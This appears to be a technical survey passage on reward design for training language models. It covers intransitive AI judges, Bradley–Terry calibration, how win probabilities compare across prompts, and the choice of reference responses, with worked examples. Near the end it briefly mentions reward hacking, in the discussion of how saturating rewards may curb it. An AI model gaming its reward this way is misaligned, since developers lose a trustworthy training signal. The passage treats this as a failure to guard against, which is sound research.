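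Judges have the same problem during their own training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that all the sampled judgements chose the same side in 78% of groups. Its developers added a reward for well-calibrated scores, which still differ within such groups. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, to avoid amplifying small differences. Jia and colleagues dropped groups in which their judge was always right or always wrong. Late in training, this removed more than 95% of the data, and they had to stop early.

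Another solution is to compare the outputs with one another. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a baseline that compares every pair in the group and rewards each output with its win rate. The outputs can't all win, but 16 outputs require 120 comparisons, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders. *ArenaRL* (2026) reduces the number of comparisons with a seeded knockout tournament. *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the policy's greedy response as an anchor to seed the outputs, then runs the knockout. It gives the best output a reward of 1 and the worst 0, with the others spaced evenly between them. These rewards always produce a training signal, even when the outputs are equally good and their ranks are mostly due to chance.

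### When the order depends on the reference

Suppose a judge compares two outputs, A and B, with two possible references, R1 and R2.

| Output | Probability of beating R1 | Probability of beating R2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Training against R1 favours A, and training against R2 favours B. If the reward is the win probability, β = 0.1, and A and B start out equally likely, the optimal policy writes A 2.7 times as often as B when trained against R1, and B 4.5 times as often as A when trained against R2.

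No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this table. The log-odds of A and B against R1 are 0.85 and 0.41, so A's score would have to be 0.44 higher than B's. Against R2 the log-odds are −0.41 and 0.20, so B's score would have to be 0.61 higher than A's. With separate scores, changing the reference can change the size of the gap between two rewards, but not which one is higher.

This can happen even when the judge's preferences don't form a cycle. The ranking B, R2, A, R1 agrees with all four majority preferences in the table. These preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X usually beats Z. The strong version also requires X to beat Z at least as often as X beats Y and as Y beats Z. The table violates the strong version because B beats R1 less often than A does. Counting cycles therefore misses some of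 the cases that matter for training.

### How often judges are intransitive

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took three models' responses to each instruction in AlpacaEval and had a judge compare all three pairs, twice in each order. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 8.5% of instructions when the three models were of similar quality and on 4.0% when they clearly differed in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 21% to 23% of instructions in every case. A judge that chose at random for each pair would have intransitive preferences 25% of the time.

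Position bias explains much of this intransitivity but not all. It affected more than 96% of the instructions that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. But GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes intransitive even when swapping the order of the outputs changed none of its three preferences. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over both orders gave 17% to 44% less intransitivity than picking an order at random. Asking the judge to reason first reduced its position bias but made its preferences more intransitive, and so did allowing ties.

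Both of those judges are now old, and later results vary widely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a judge called JEV compared every pair among 80 political science texts and produced cycles in 639 of 82,160 triples (0.8%). In a separate count, it satisfied weak transitivity in 98.4% of ordered triples and strong transitivity in 80.2%. Rates from different papers are hard to compare, partly because some papers define a violation more broadly. For example, *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts a violation when a judge rates X equal to Y and Y equal to Z but prefers X to Z.

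Some cycles come only from noise on close pairs. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, preferring X to Y and Y to Z with probability 0.6 each, and therefore X to Z with probability 0.69. If it gives one random verdict per pair, it produces a cycle 22% of the time. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a well-calibrated judge should be inconsistent on close pairs, and cites a finding that ties account for 85% to 90% of transitivity violations. JEV's verdicts fit this account. Swapping the texts changed the winner in 11% of pairs where its confidence was between 0.5 and 0.7, but in none where it was above 0.95.

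However, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of strong transitivity in every combination of model and dataset it tested, and rejected the explanation that they were random errors around a single ranking. Its data include choices in moral dilemmas, where a model may weigh several values at once, so the result may not fully apply to judgements of response quality.

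### Filtering cycles or averaging over references

One way to deal with intransitivity is to remove the conflicting judgements. *ELSPR* (2025) removes them from the data used to train judges, and *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles in the judgements used to train policies as a sign of unreliable verdicts. The second paper concedes that some cycles are genuine. One response may be more accurate, another more creative and a third clearer, and a judge could reasonably prefer each to one of the others, in which case filtering would discard real preferences.

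Averaging over several references gives each output a single reward, so the outputs always have a consistent order, but that order depends on the mix of references. With R1 and R2 in equal parts, B leads A by 0.575 to 0.55. If R1 makes up more than 60% of the mix, A leads. Fu and colleagues found that one reference worked about as well as ten. However, they used separate scores, which can't produce such a reversal, so their result doesn't show how many references a direct judge needs.

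Sampling references from a policy is a natural way to define the mix, because each possible reference counts in proportion to how often the policy would produce it. The mix stays fixed if the references come from the starting policy, but changes with training if they come from the current group. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. When the policy mostly produces A, C gets the highest reward. Once it mostly produces C, B gets the highest reward, and after that A does again. Without a KL penalty, the only policy that couldn't get a higher reward by changing is one that produces all three equally often, and training may keep cycling without reaching it.

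## Whether a win probability means the same on different prompts

A developer who averages win probabilities over prompts treats 0.7 on a request for a poem as equal to 0.7 on a question about tax. Calling the two numbers comparable could mean that the per-prompt offset affects neither, that 70% of people would choose the output over the reference in both cases, or that raising either number by 0.1 is equally valuable.

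Subtracting the reference score guarantees only that an offset shared by all responses to a prompt has no effect. Researchers can test whether people choose a response with a win probability of 0.7 over the reference 70% of the time by asking them to compare the two. No amount of comparison data can show that a 0.7 is worth the same on two prompts, because a choice between two responses to one prompt contains no information about how much that prompt matters.

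Even the guarantee about the offset holds only if the same reward model scores both responses. Suppose a team retrains its reward model but keeps the old reference scores. If the new model scores an output 7 and its reference 5, the win probability is 0.88. But if the old model scored everything on that prompt 8 points lower, the stored reference score is −3, and the team calculates a win probability of 0.99995.

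### Whether 0.7 matches 70% of choices

A reward model is calibrated if people choose a response 70% of the time whenever the model gives it a 0.7 probability of winning. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley–Terry loss is, apart from a constant, the KL divergence between the actual shares of choices and the predicted probabilities, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If some set of scores can reproduce all the shares, the loss is lowest when the scores do so. Otherwise, the best fit gives up accuracy on rare pairs to gain it on common ones.

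The proof doesn't cover pairs that are absent from the data. A trained policy produces many of these, since training pushes it towards responses that earlier models rarely wrote.

Fu and colleagues checked calibration on such a policy's outputs by comparing the reward model's win probabilities with how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred the policy's response to the SFT model's. The two agreed up to a win probability of about 0.8, however the reward had been transformed. Above 0.8 the relationship weakened, so a win probability of 0.95 was a poor guide to DeepSeek-V3's preferences. Calibration was worse overall for the methods that change the reward model itself.

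This is encouraging for moderate win probabilities, but it doesn't test whether they are comparable across prompts. DeepSeek-V3 gives one verdict per prompt (a win, a loss or a tie), but calibration requires the share of people who would choose the output. The win rate pools the verdicts on 256 test prompts, and pooling can hide large errors. Suppose a reward model gives every output a 0.7 probability of winning, but people choose the output 90% of the time on factual questions and 50% of the time on stories. If the test contains equal numbers of each, people choose the output 70% of the time overall, so the reward model looks perfectly calibrated even though the outputs on stories are no better than the references.

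Other calibration results have the same limitation. *WildReward* (2026) tests its reward models on RM-Bench, which marks the better response in each pair. It uses half the data to fit a and b in the formula sigmoid(a × score difference + b). On the other half, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was below 3%. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recalibrates public preference models by sorting their predictions into bins and replacing each prediction with the frequency observed in its bin, which brought predictions closer to observed preferences on both datasets. But each method applies a single correction to all prompts. In the example with facts and stories, neither would change the predictions, because the pooled predictions are already right.

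#### Differences between domains, writers and prompts

*DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models with human votes in four domains, leaving out ties. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the response the person preferred.

| Domain | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
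| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

These figures measure accuracy rather than calibration, but a calibrated model's average confidence in its favoured response equals its accuracy. To be calibrated, the public model would have to average about 57% confidence on coding and 71% on mathematics. If its score differences are about as large in both domains, its win probabilities are too high on coding, too low on mathematics, or both. *DualEval* gives no confidence figures, so we can't check this. The samples are modest, but the accuracy gap between coding and mathematics is about 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance.

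A reward model's errors can also depend on which language model wrote the responses. *CHARM* (2025) compared a reward model's win rates with those implied by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two language models' answers and vote for the better one. The reward model overvalued some language models relative to these ratings. If it overvalues the model that wrote the reference responses, win probabilities against those responses will be too low, especially on prompts where they show more of the traits the reward model favours.

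*InfAlign* (2024) took 10 random prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, sampled 100 responses to each from the starting policy, and plotted each response's score against its rank among the 100. On most prompts the points strayed from the diagonal, by amounts that varied between prompts. The same rise in score therefore moves a response past more of the other responses on some prompts than on others. The paper uses "calibration" to mean that scores match ranks, and the experiment involved no human votes, so it doesn't test whether a score of 0.7 means that people choose the response 70% of the time. The quantile reward removes the unevenness by definition, but it still measures rank rather than the share of people who prefer a response.

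#### What a proper test would take

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines a prediction as calibrated if, for every prompt and pair of responses, the predicted share of annotators who prefer each response matches the actual share. The paper applies this definition to a group of reward models that vote, but it can also be applied to a single win probability.

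A few votes give a poor estimate of the share. If the true share is p and n people vote, the squared error of the estimate averages p(1 − p)/n. With a true share of 0.7 and four voters, the typical error is 0.23. Estimating that share to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, would take about 320 votes per pair, but preference datasets usually contain only one for each.

Testing by domain requires far less data. With 400 coding comparisons in which the reward model gives the output a win probability near 0.7, the standard error of the observed win rate is only 2.3 percentage points, even with one vote per comparison. A developer could test coding, medicine and fiction separately and fit a correction for each.

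Another option is to train a judge from the start to predict the share of people who prefer one response to the other. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) fine-tunes judges to state this share as a probability, using the average of several annotators' votes as the target. It also trains judges by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the Brier score or the log score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the vote, counted as 1 or 0. If 70% of people prefer a response, stating 0.7 gives the lowest expected penalty, so a judge can learn the share even from one vote per pair, if it trains on enough similar pairs.

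### Why the unit is choice noise

A perfectly calibrated win probability still measures quality in an odd unit. Zeng and colleagues' derivation of the Bradley–Terry model assumes that labellers' random errors have the same size everywhere. Suppose instead that a response is worth u(x, y), on a scale that means the same on every prompt, and that labellers' errors on prompt x have size s(x). The same derivation gives

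P(a labeller prefers y to y' on prompt x) = sigmoid([u(x, y) − u(x, y')] / s(x)).

A reward model that fits these choices learns r(x, y) = u(x, y)/s(x) + c(x). Subtracting the reference score removes c(x) but not the division by s(x), so the centred reward measures the difference in worth relative to the size of labellers' errors on that prompt.

The table shows three prompts on which the output is worth 2 units more than the reference. The last column gives the factor by which the optimal policy for the centred reward with β = 1 raises the output's likelihood relative to the reference.

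| Size of labellers' errors, s(x) | Centred reward | Win probability | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.98 | 55 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.6 |

The improvement is equally valuable on all three prompts, but training pushes the model toward it much harder on prompts where labellers agree. Errors might be small when the question has a checkable answer, and large when the instructions are vague or the labellers lack the expertise to judge.

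Comparisons alone can't separate the worth of responses from labellers' errors. If the worth of every response to a prompt doubled and labellers' errors on it doubled too, every choice probability would stay the same. Halpern and colleagues report that, on average, 84% of annotators sided with the majority on Reddit summaries, compared with 74% on HelpSteer2 and 63% on MultiPref, which both contain general prompts. Labellers may judge summaries more reliably, or the summaries in each pair may have differed more in quality. The percentages also depend on the number of votes per pair, since four people choosing at random would produce an average majority of 69%. MultiPref has four annotators per pair but falls below that, probably because of how ties were counted.

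If the reward is the centred score, GRPO removes s(x) by dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. But this gives a prompt whose outputs are all nearly equally good as much weight as one whose outputs differ greatly in quality.

With synthetic comparisons, the unit may be unrelated to human judgments. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the preferred responses come from a "good" generator and the rejected ones independently from a "bad" generator, a response's Bradley–Terry score is the log of the ratio between the good generator's probability of writing it and the bad generator's. A response that the good generator writes twice as often as the bad one therefore has a win probability of 2/3 against a response that both write equally often. On prompts where the good generator has a recognisable habit, such as a standard opening phrase, that habit alone can produce a large score.

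#### When people want different things

Labellers also disagree because their tastes and needs differ, and an error term describes this badly. Suppose 70% of users slightly prefer a recipe without a note about nuts, and leaving out the note makes the recipe worth 1 unit more to each of them. The other 30% have a nut allergy, and leaving out the note makes the recipe worth 5 units less to each of them. The shorter recipe has a calibrated win probability of 0.7, but it is worth 0.8 units less on average.

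Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyse this problem on a single prompt. Each user has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses one response over another with probability sigmoid(k × difference in utility), where a larger k means smaller errors. If one user answered the same comparisons many times, we could infer that user's utilities, up to a constant, from how often they chose each response. But if each user answers only once, many different populations could have produced the same votes. For k = 5, they prove that for some populations, any training method achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average utility.

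This happens because the sigmoid is curved. If the chance of a vote rose linearly with utility, we could calculate the average utility from the average vote. But the sigmoid flattens, so a user with a very strong preference adds little more to the vote than one with a moderate preference. Their proof averages over users who answer one prompt, but summing win probabilities over prompts also applies the sigmoid to each difference in utility before adding.

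### Equal shares and unequal stakes

Suppose 80% of labellers prefer an email with a slightly warmer greeting to the reference email. On another prompt, the reference gives the wrong dose of a medicine, and 80% prefer a response that gives the correct dose, because the other 20% don't notice the error. Both preferred responses have a win probability of 0.80, a centred reward of 1.39 and a log-sigmoid reward of −0.22. Even if correcting the dose is worth 100 times as much as warming the greeting, any reward that depends only on the win probability will be the same for both.

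Suppose one policy writes the warmer greeting and the wrong dose, and another writes the plain greeting and the correct dose. Each has a win probability of 0.5 on the prompt where it matches the reference and 0.8 on the other, so both average 0.65. The average improvement in worth is 0.5 units for the first policy and 50 for the second. If 81% of labellers had preferred the warmer greeting, the policy with the wrong dose would have had the higher average win probability.

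If a policy could fit every prompt independently, it wouldn't need to choose between improving the greeting and improving the dose, but the stakes would still matter for how far it moves from the starting policy. With the win probability as the reward, β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy writes the correct dose 20 times as often as the wrong one. So it gives the wrong dose in about 5% of its answers, as often as it writes the plain greeting.

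A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so improving some answers can worsen others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. They interpret this as the algorithm making trade-offs without data on which ones people want. Some of these increases could instead be ordinary failures to generalise.

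They also prove that no algorithm that receives only yes-or-no comparisons can always pick the model the developer would most prefer. For example, there might be two prompts and two available models, one that improves the response to the first prompt and one that improves the response to the second. A developer who cares mostly about the first prompt and one who cares mostly about the second would collect identical comparisons but want different models. An algorithm that receives only the comparisons has to give both developers the same model.

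The theorem covers single verdicts, but vote shares can also fail to show how much people care. Whitfill and Slocum give two cases in which nearly everyone agrees. Almost all labellers would prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost all would prefer accurate health advice to dangerous advice. The vote shares are the same, even though much more is at stake in the choice of health advice.

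This reply is convincing for obvious mistakes, but it assumes that the size of labellers' errors differs between prompts. If the errors were the same size everywhere, in units of worth, a gap of 100 units would produce a much higher share than a gap of 1. In principle, the share would then show how much was at stake, though very high shares are hard to tell apart in a finite sample. The comparisons can't confirm that the errors are equal, and the spelling example suggests that they aren't, since people reliably spot a spelling mistake without thinking it important.

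#### Asking how much people would pay

To address this, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to get one response instead of another, for over 25,000 pairs from Anthropic's conversations and Chatbot Arena. Labellers said that this took them 6–10% longer per example than choosing the better response. Replacing a spreadsheet error message with an actual list of data structures was worth 6.34 in the resulting units, while replacing an adequate explanation of "nuclear family" with a more formal one was worth 0.13. Whitfill and Slocum then fit differences in score to these amounts, and prove that with complete data, maximising the average score selects the most preferred model.

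Two reported results suggest that payment amounts contain information that choices lack. The first is that a model trained on payments predicted held-out payments with a squared error 56% lower than a model trained on choices. However, scores from choices are in units of choice noise and payments are in money, so part of that gap comes from the units unless the two were first put on the same scale. The second is that payments have a more sharply peaked distribution than the Bradley–Terry model implies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model restricts only labellers' errors on a given pair and allows any distribution of quality differences across pairs.

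Asking labellers what they would pay wouldn't fix the medicine example either, because a labeller who doesn't notice the wrong dose would pay nothing to correct it. The payments are also hypothetical, and the theorem concerns the developer's preferences, which may differ from the labellers'. Still, Whitfill and Slocum found that models trained on payments did better on preference-based benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

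### Uneven references

Average win probabilities can mislead even if the stakes and labellers' errors are the same on every prompt. Suppose quality is measured on one scale, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, and the reference has a quality of 4 on prompt 1 and 8 on prompt 2. An output of quality 4 then has a win probability of 0.50 on prompt 1 but 0.02 on prompt 2.

From there, policy A improves its answer to prompt 1 by one unit, and policy B improves its answer to prompt 2 by two units.

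| | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality on prompt 1 (reference 4) | 5 | 4 |
| Quality on prompt 2 (reference 8) | 4 | 6 |
| Average quality | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Win probability on prompt 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Win probability on prompt 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Average win probability | 0.37 | 0.31 |

Policy B is better on average, but policy A has the higher average win probability. The sigmoid is steep near the weak reference's quality and almost flat far below the strong reference's, so B's larger improvement raises its win probability by only 0.10. If both references had a quality of 4, the average win probabilities would be 0.62 for A and 0.69 for B, which ranks the policies correctly.

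Under these assumptions, the average centred reward always ranks policies by average quality, because it subtracts the same reference scores from both policies. Here it ranks B first, with −1.0 against −1.5 for A. The log-sigmoid also ranks B first, since it stays steep below the reference. It fails when a reference is so weak that every output beats it. If the reference on one prompt has a quality of 0, raising an output from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016 to the log-sigmoid reward, but on another prompt with a reference at 4, raising an output from 4 to 5 adds 0.38.

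References from the SFT model vary in quality whenever that model answers some kinds of prompt better than others. A win probability against them measures improvement over the SFT model, so a poor answer can still get a high win probability if the reference is worse.

### The case for averaging win probabilities anyway

A defender of the win probability can argue that comparisons identify it. Pukdee and colleagues call it the fundamental object that comparison data encode, and it exists whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is right. Nobody observed the responses' worth, and a developer who prefers worth or some other quantity has to add assumptions that the data can't check.

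Zhang and Ranganath's theorem supports this argument. It shows that any measure meeting two conditions must be an average of h(win probability) for some increasing function h. First, for a single prompt, output and opposing response, the measure rises with the probability that people prefer the output. Second, for a mixture of prompts, outputs or opponents, the measure is the average over the mixture, weighted by how common each one is. Evaluators already report average win rates, so a developer who trains on the win probability directly optimizes the number that others will use to judge the model.

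Averaging raw scores doesn't avoid the problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it is equivalent to choosing the log-odds for h, a result that Zhang and Ranganath credit to Azar and colleagues. The log-odds depend just as much on choice noise, and they give enormous weight to near-certain wins. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 on one prompt counts as much as moving from 0.50 to 0.91 on another. With the plain win probability, no prompt can contribute more than 1 to the total. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), which concerns image generators, adopts the expected win rate over a reference model partly for this reason. It argues that a reward model can rank images well even when its scores measure their quality poorly, and that a bounded range makes several rewards easier to combine.

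Averaging win probabilities can also give nearly the same ranking as averaging quality, if labellers' errors are about the same size on all prompts and the references are about as good as the outputs. When the output and the reference are close in quality, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, sigmoid(d) ≈ 0.5 + d/4, where d is the difference in quality. At d = 1, the line gives 0.75 and the sigmoid gives 0.73. References from the SFT model are about as good as the outputs early in training, but they fall behind as the policy improves.

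### The argument that preferences are not utilities

Wang and colleagues object that Bradley–Terry rewards don't automatically correspond to utilities. They give an example with three responses to one prompt. The second is far more useful than the first, and the third is only slightly more useful than the second, but the reward model's scores rise equally at each step. Their log-sigmoid transformation handles this case by flattening the reward above the reference. It doesn't help across prompts, because a greeting and an answer about a drug dose still get equal rewards if their win probabilities are equal.

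Zhang and Ranganath's theorem doesn't answer the objection either, because it only shows what a measure must look like if equal win probabilities on different prompts count equally. Its conditions require a single function h for all prompts and then a plain average. A measure that counted the win probability on medical prompts 100 times as heavily would break the first condition, even though it uses the same preferences.

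Defenders reasonably reply that the developer can choose the distribution of prompts. In Zhang and Ranganath's framework, the developer specifies this distribution, and one who cares more about medicine can give medical prompts more weight. In the example with two policies, giving the dose prompt 100 times the weight of the greeting raises the careful policy's average to about 0.80 and leaves the other's near 0.50. The weights make the developer's values explicit, and labellers have only the simple task of choosing between responses.

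For evaluation, that reply is largely adequate when the stakes depend on the prompt. For training, sampling the important prompts more often may not be enough. It multiplies both the reward and the KL penalty on those prompts, so the optimal policy for each prompt doesn't change. The correct dose remains only 20 times as likely as the wrong one. More frequent sampling helps only when the network's capacity or training time is too limited to fit every prompt well. To change the optimum, the developer has to multiply the reward alone or lower β on those prompts. Halving β to 0.05 would make the correct dose 400 times as likely and reduce wrong doses to about 0.25% of answers.

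Weights on prompts can't help when the stakes differ within a single prompt. Suppose an answer to a medical question could be improved by making its tone warmer or by correcting a dose, and 80% of labellers prefer each change. Any weight on the prompt multiplies both gains equally. Better-informed labellers would help somewhat, since pharmacists would choose the correct dose nearly every time. But an improvement over a reference can raise the win probability by at most 0.5, from 0.5 to 1, and the warmer tone already raises it by 0.3. Correcting the dose can therefore count for at most about 1.7 times as much as the warmer tone, however dangerous the wrong dose is.

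## How the choice and quality of the reference change the result

The same output can have almost any win probability, depending on the reference it is compared with. Suppose the SFT model's responses to a prompt have a mean score of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the policy's output scores 7.

| Reference | Score of the reference | Win probability of the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A poor SFT response | 3 | 0.98 |
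| The mean of the SFT scores | 5 | 0.88 |
| The 85th percentile of the SFT scores | 7.1 | 0.48 |
| A stronger model's answer | 10 | 0.05 |

Labellers' comparisons can't settle which reference to use, so the developer has to decide what the trained model should be better than.

### What each reference makes the reward mean

When the reference is a single response from the SFT model, the average win probability over many draws is the chance of beating the SFT model. But on any one prompt, the draw may be unusually good or bad. If the scores in the example are normally distributed, about 16% of SFT responses score below 3 and another 16% score above 7. The output's win probability is above 0.98 against the weaker group and below 0.50 against the stronger one.

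Shen and colleagues average the scores of several SFT responses to get a steadier measure of how well the SFT model handles the prompt. But the mean may not match the score of any response the model would write. If half of its responses score 1 and half score 9, the mean is 5, and a policy that always scores 9 beats the mean every time without writing anything better than the SFT model already does.

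Wang and colleagues wanted a reference score that represents a good response, that the model can achieve, and that falls in the range where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. They chose the 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores as a default. To estimate it, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They then trained one model to predict the mean from the prompt and another to predict the standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 85th percentile is the mean plus 1.04 standard deviations.

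That assumption can set the standard too high. If 80% of the responses score 5 and the other 20% are broken and score −5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 4. The broken responses widen the spread so much that the formula gives 7.1, although the true 85th percentile is 5 and no response scores higher. A percentile also has no text, so a judge that compares two responses directly can't use it. A developer with such a judge could use the tenth-best of the 64 responses instead.

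Wang and colleagues use a stock refusal as the reference for harmlessness. The refusal is already safe enough, and the reward measures whether a labeller would find the output even less harmful. The same refusal would be a poor reference for helpfulness, because almost any attempt at an answer would be more helpful.

When the reference is a human-written answer, the reward is the chance that the model's output beats a person's. Xu, Zuo and colleagues consider a human-written reference ideal, but writing one for every prompt is expensive. *Echo-N1* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to empathetic conversation, instead reuses high-scoring answers that were preferred in its preference data. These cost nothing extra, but being preferred shows only that an answer beat one alternative, which may have been bad.

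Lei and colleagues used answers from stronger models as references. They argue that a model trained to imitate such answers can't become better than its teacher, whereas a reward for beating them doesn't impose this limit. When they fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on high-quality references from the same data, its average over three writing benchmarks fell from 82.17 to 82.00. Reinforcement learning against the references, with the schedule described below, raised the average to 84.49.

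### When the reference is too weak or too strong

The next table shows how much more reward an output that scores 7 gets than one that scores 5, as the reference's score rises from far below both to far above both. With raw scores, the difference is always 2.

| Score of the reference | Difference in sigmoid reward | Difference in log-sigmoid reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
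| 6 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 1.89 |
| 12 | 0.006 | 1.99 |

If the reference is too weak, both the sigmoid and log-sigmoid rewards saturate early. If it is too strong, the sigmoid is almost flat, and the log-sigmoid behaves like the raw score, so the ceiling that should discourage reward hacking is out of reach. For example, if two outputs score 5 and 7 and start out equally likely, the optimal policy for the sigmoid reward with β = 0.1 writes the better one about 100 times as often as the worse one when the reference scores 6, but only 1.06 times as often when the reference scores 0 or 12.

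Early saturation can be useful because it stops training from pursuing higher scores that no longer reflect quality. In the UltraFeedback experiment by Fu and colleagues, the reward model's win probabilities tracked the judge's verdicts only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a reward 1.4 points above the SFT reference. Against a reference 3 points stronger, an output at that limit would have a win probability of 0.17. The sigmoid would keep getting steeper for another 1.6 points, so the training incentive would be strongest where the reward model is unreliable. A stronger reference is therefore safer when the reward model stays accurate well above the SFT model's level.

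#### Levels as weights

Wang and colleagues used lower references when they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, because satisfying both goals is harder and so they expected the rewards to saturate later. The reference levels also replaced the weights that developers normally put on each reward. Lowering the reference for one reward makes it saturate sooner, which shifts training toward the other.

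For choosing the best of several SFT responses, they set both the helpfulness and harmlessness references at the SFT median, because equal weights had worked best for the sum of raw scores. For reinforcement learning, the best weights had been 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They say these choices are probably not optimal.

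A rough calculation suggests that the change was about the right size. Suppose the SFT scores for both properties have a standard deviation of 2, and an output is at the median on both. The 75th percentile is 1.4 points above the median, so a small gain in the helpfulness score raises the log-sigmoid reward 1.6 times as much as an equal gain in harmlessness, close to the ratio of 1.5 given by the weights of 0.6 and 0.4. For an output 4 points above the median on both properties, the ratio rises from 1.6 to 3.8, so the balance shifts towards helpfulness as the policy improves.

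### Which model makes the best anchor

The largest study of reference level concerns evaluation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how the choice of anchor changes a ranking of 22 models. They used the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, which include 500 difficult user queries and 250 creative-writing requests. Five judges each compared every pair of models on every prompt, making 173,250 comparisons per judge and 866,250 in total. The researchers built a full ranking from each judge's comparisons.

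They then used each model in turn as the anchor, ranked the models by their results against it alone, and compared that ranking with the same judge's full ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation ranged from 0.818 with o3 as the anchor to 0.957 with Gemma 3 27B. The 22 models form 231 pairs, so the o3 ranking reversed about 21 of them and the Gemma ranking about 5. o3 was at the top of the group and Gemma was near the middle. Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model in this group, gave a correlation of 0.827 as the anchor, almost as low as o3's.

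The evidence against strong anchors is more consistent than the evidence against weak ones. The strongest model, o3, was the worst anchor with every judge, and its correlation fell to 0.662, or about 39 reversed pairs, with GPT-OSS 120B as the judge. Llama 4 Maverick was a poor anchor with three judges but reached 0.922 and 0.905 with the other two. In a smaller replication with 11 models on AlpacaEval, the worst anchor was Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, with a correlation of 0.600.

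Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared the rankings with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. The correlations were much lower. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, they ranged from 0.324 with o3 as the anchor to 0.581 with Qwen3 32B. Across the five judges, the gap in correlation between the best and worst anchors ranged from 0.16 to 0.30. The gap between the best and worst judges was 0.18 when each compared all pairs, so the choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. These gaps come from the full results for each anchor; the paper's summary table gives slightly different figures.

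#### Why extreme anchors do badly

Comparing two models' responses with the anchor's response to a prompt helps to rank the models only if they get different verdicts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call such a prompt informative for that pair. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, 45% of cases were informative when the anchor was o3, 58% when it was Gemma 3 27B, and 61% when it was o3 Mini, which had the highest share. Anchors with more informative cases generally produced better rankings, and the share of informative cases accounted for about 59% of the variation in rank correlation.

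Even an ideal anchor leaves many comparisons uninformative. Suppose the judge only picks a winner and a share q of the models beats the anchor on a prompt. Two models drawn at random then get different verdicts with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 0.5. The judges in this study could exceed that limit because they also distinguished slight wins and losses from clear ones. Because some models lost to o3 only slightly, o3 kept 45% of cases informative even though it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts.

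Uninformative comparisons increase the number of prompts an evaluation needs. To detect that one model wins 55% of the informative cases against another, a standard test needs 617 such cases. Getting that many takes about 1,010 prompts with the best anchor and 1,370 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. Adding more anchors helped, but less than avoiding the strongest model did. A single anchor picked at random gave an average correlation of about 0.9, compared with 0.818 for o3.

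#### What carries over to training

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked finished models and did not train any. Wasted comparisons should still be a problem in training, since identical verdicts are as useless for training as they are for ranking. Their way of checking an anchor, which reliably identified the least informative ones from samples of only 10 prompts, should also work for training. Before training, a developer could sample a few outputs per prompt and count how often those outputs get different verdicts against each candidate reference.

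The advice to choose a mediocre model means one that is average among these 22 models, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues say that comparing stronger models requires a stronger anchor. In training, the policy keeps changing, so a reference that was well matched at first can become too weak. Outputs from one policy are also likely to be closer in quality than outputs from 22 different models, so a badly matched reference may waste an even larger share of comparisons. However, saturated comparisons can also protect against reward hacking in training, whereas in evaluation they are only wasted.

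### Training against references of different quality

Lei and colleagues tested how the quality of the references affects training. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model against four sets of references and measured the results on WritingBench.

| Source of the references | WritingBench score |
| --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The starting policy | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
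| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best available references | 82.51 |

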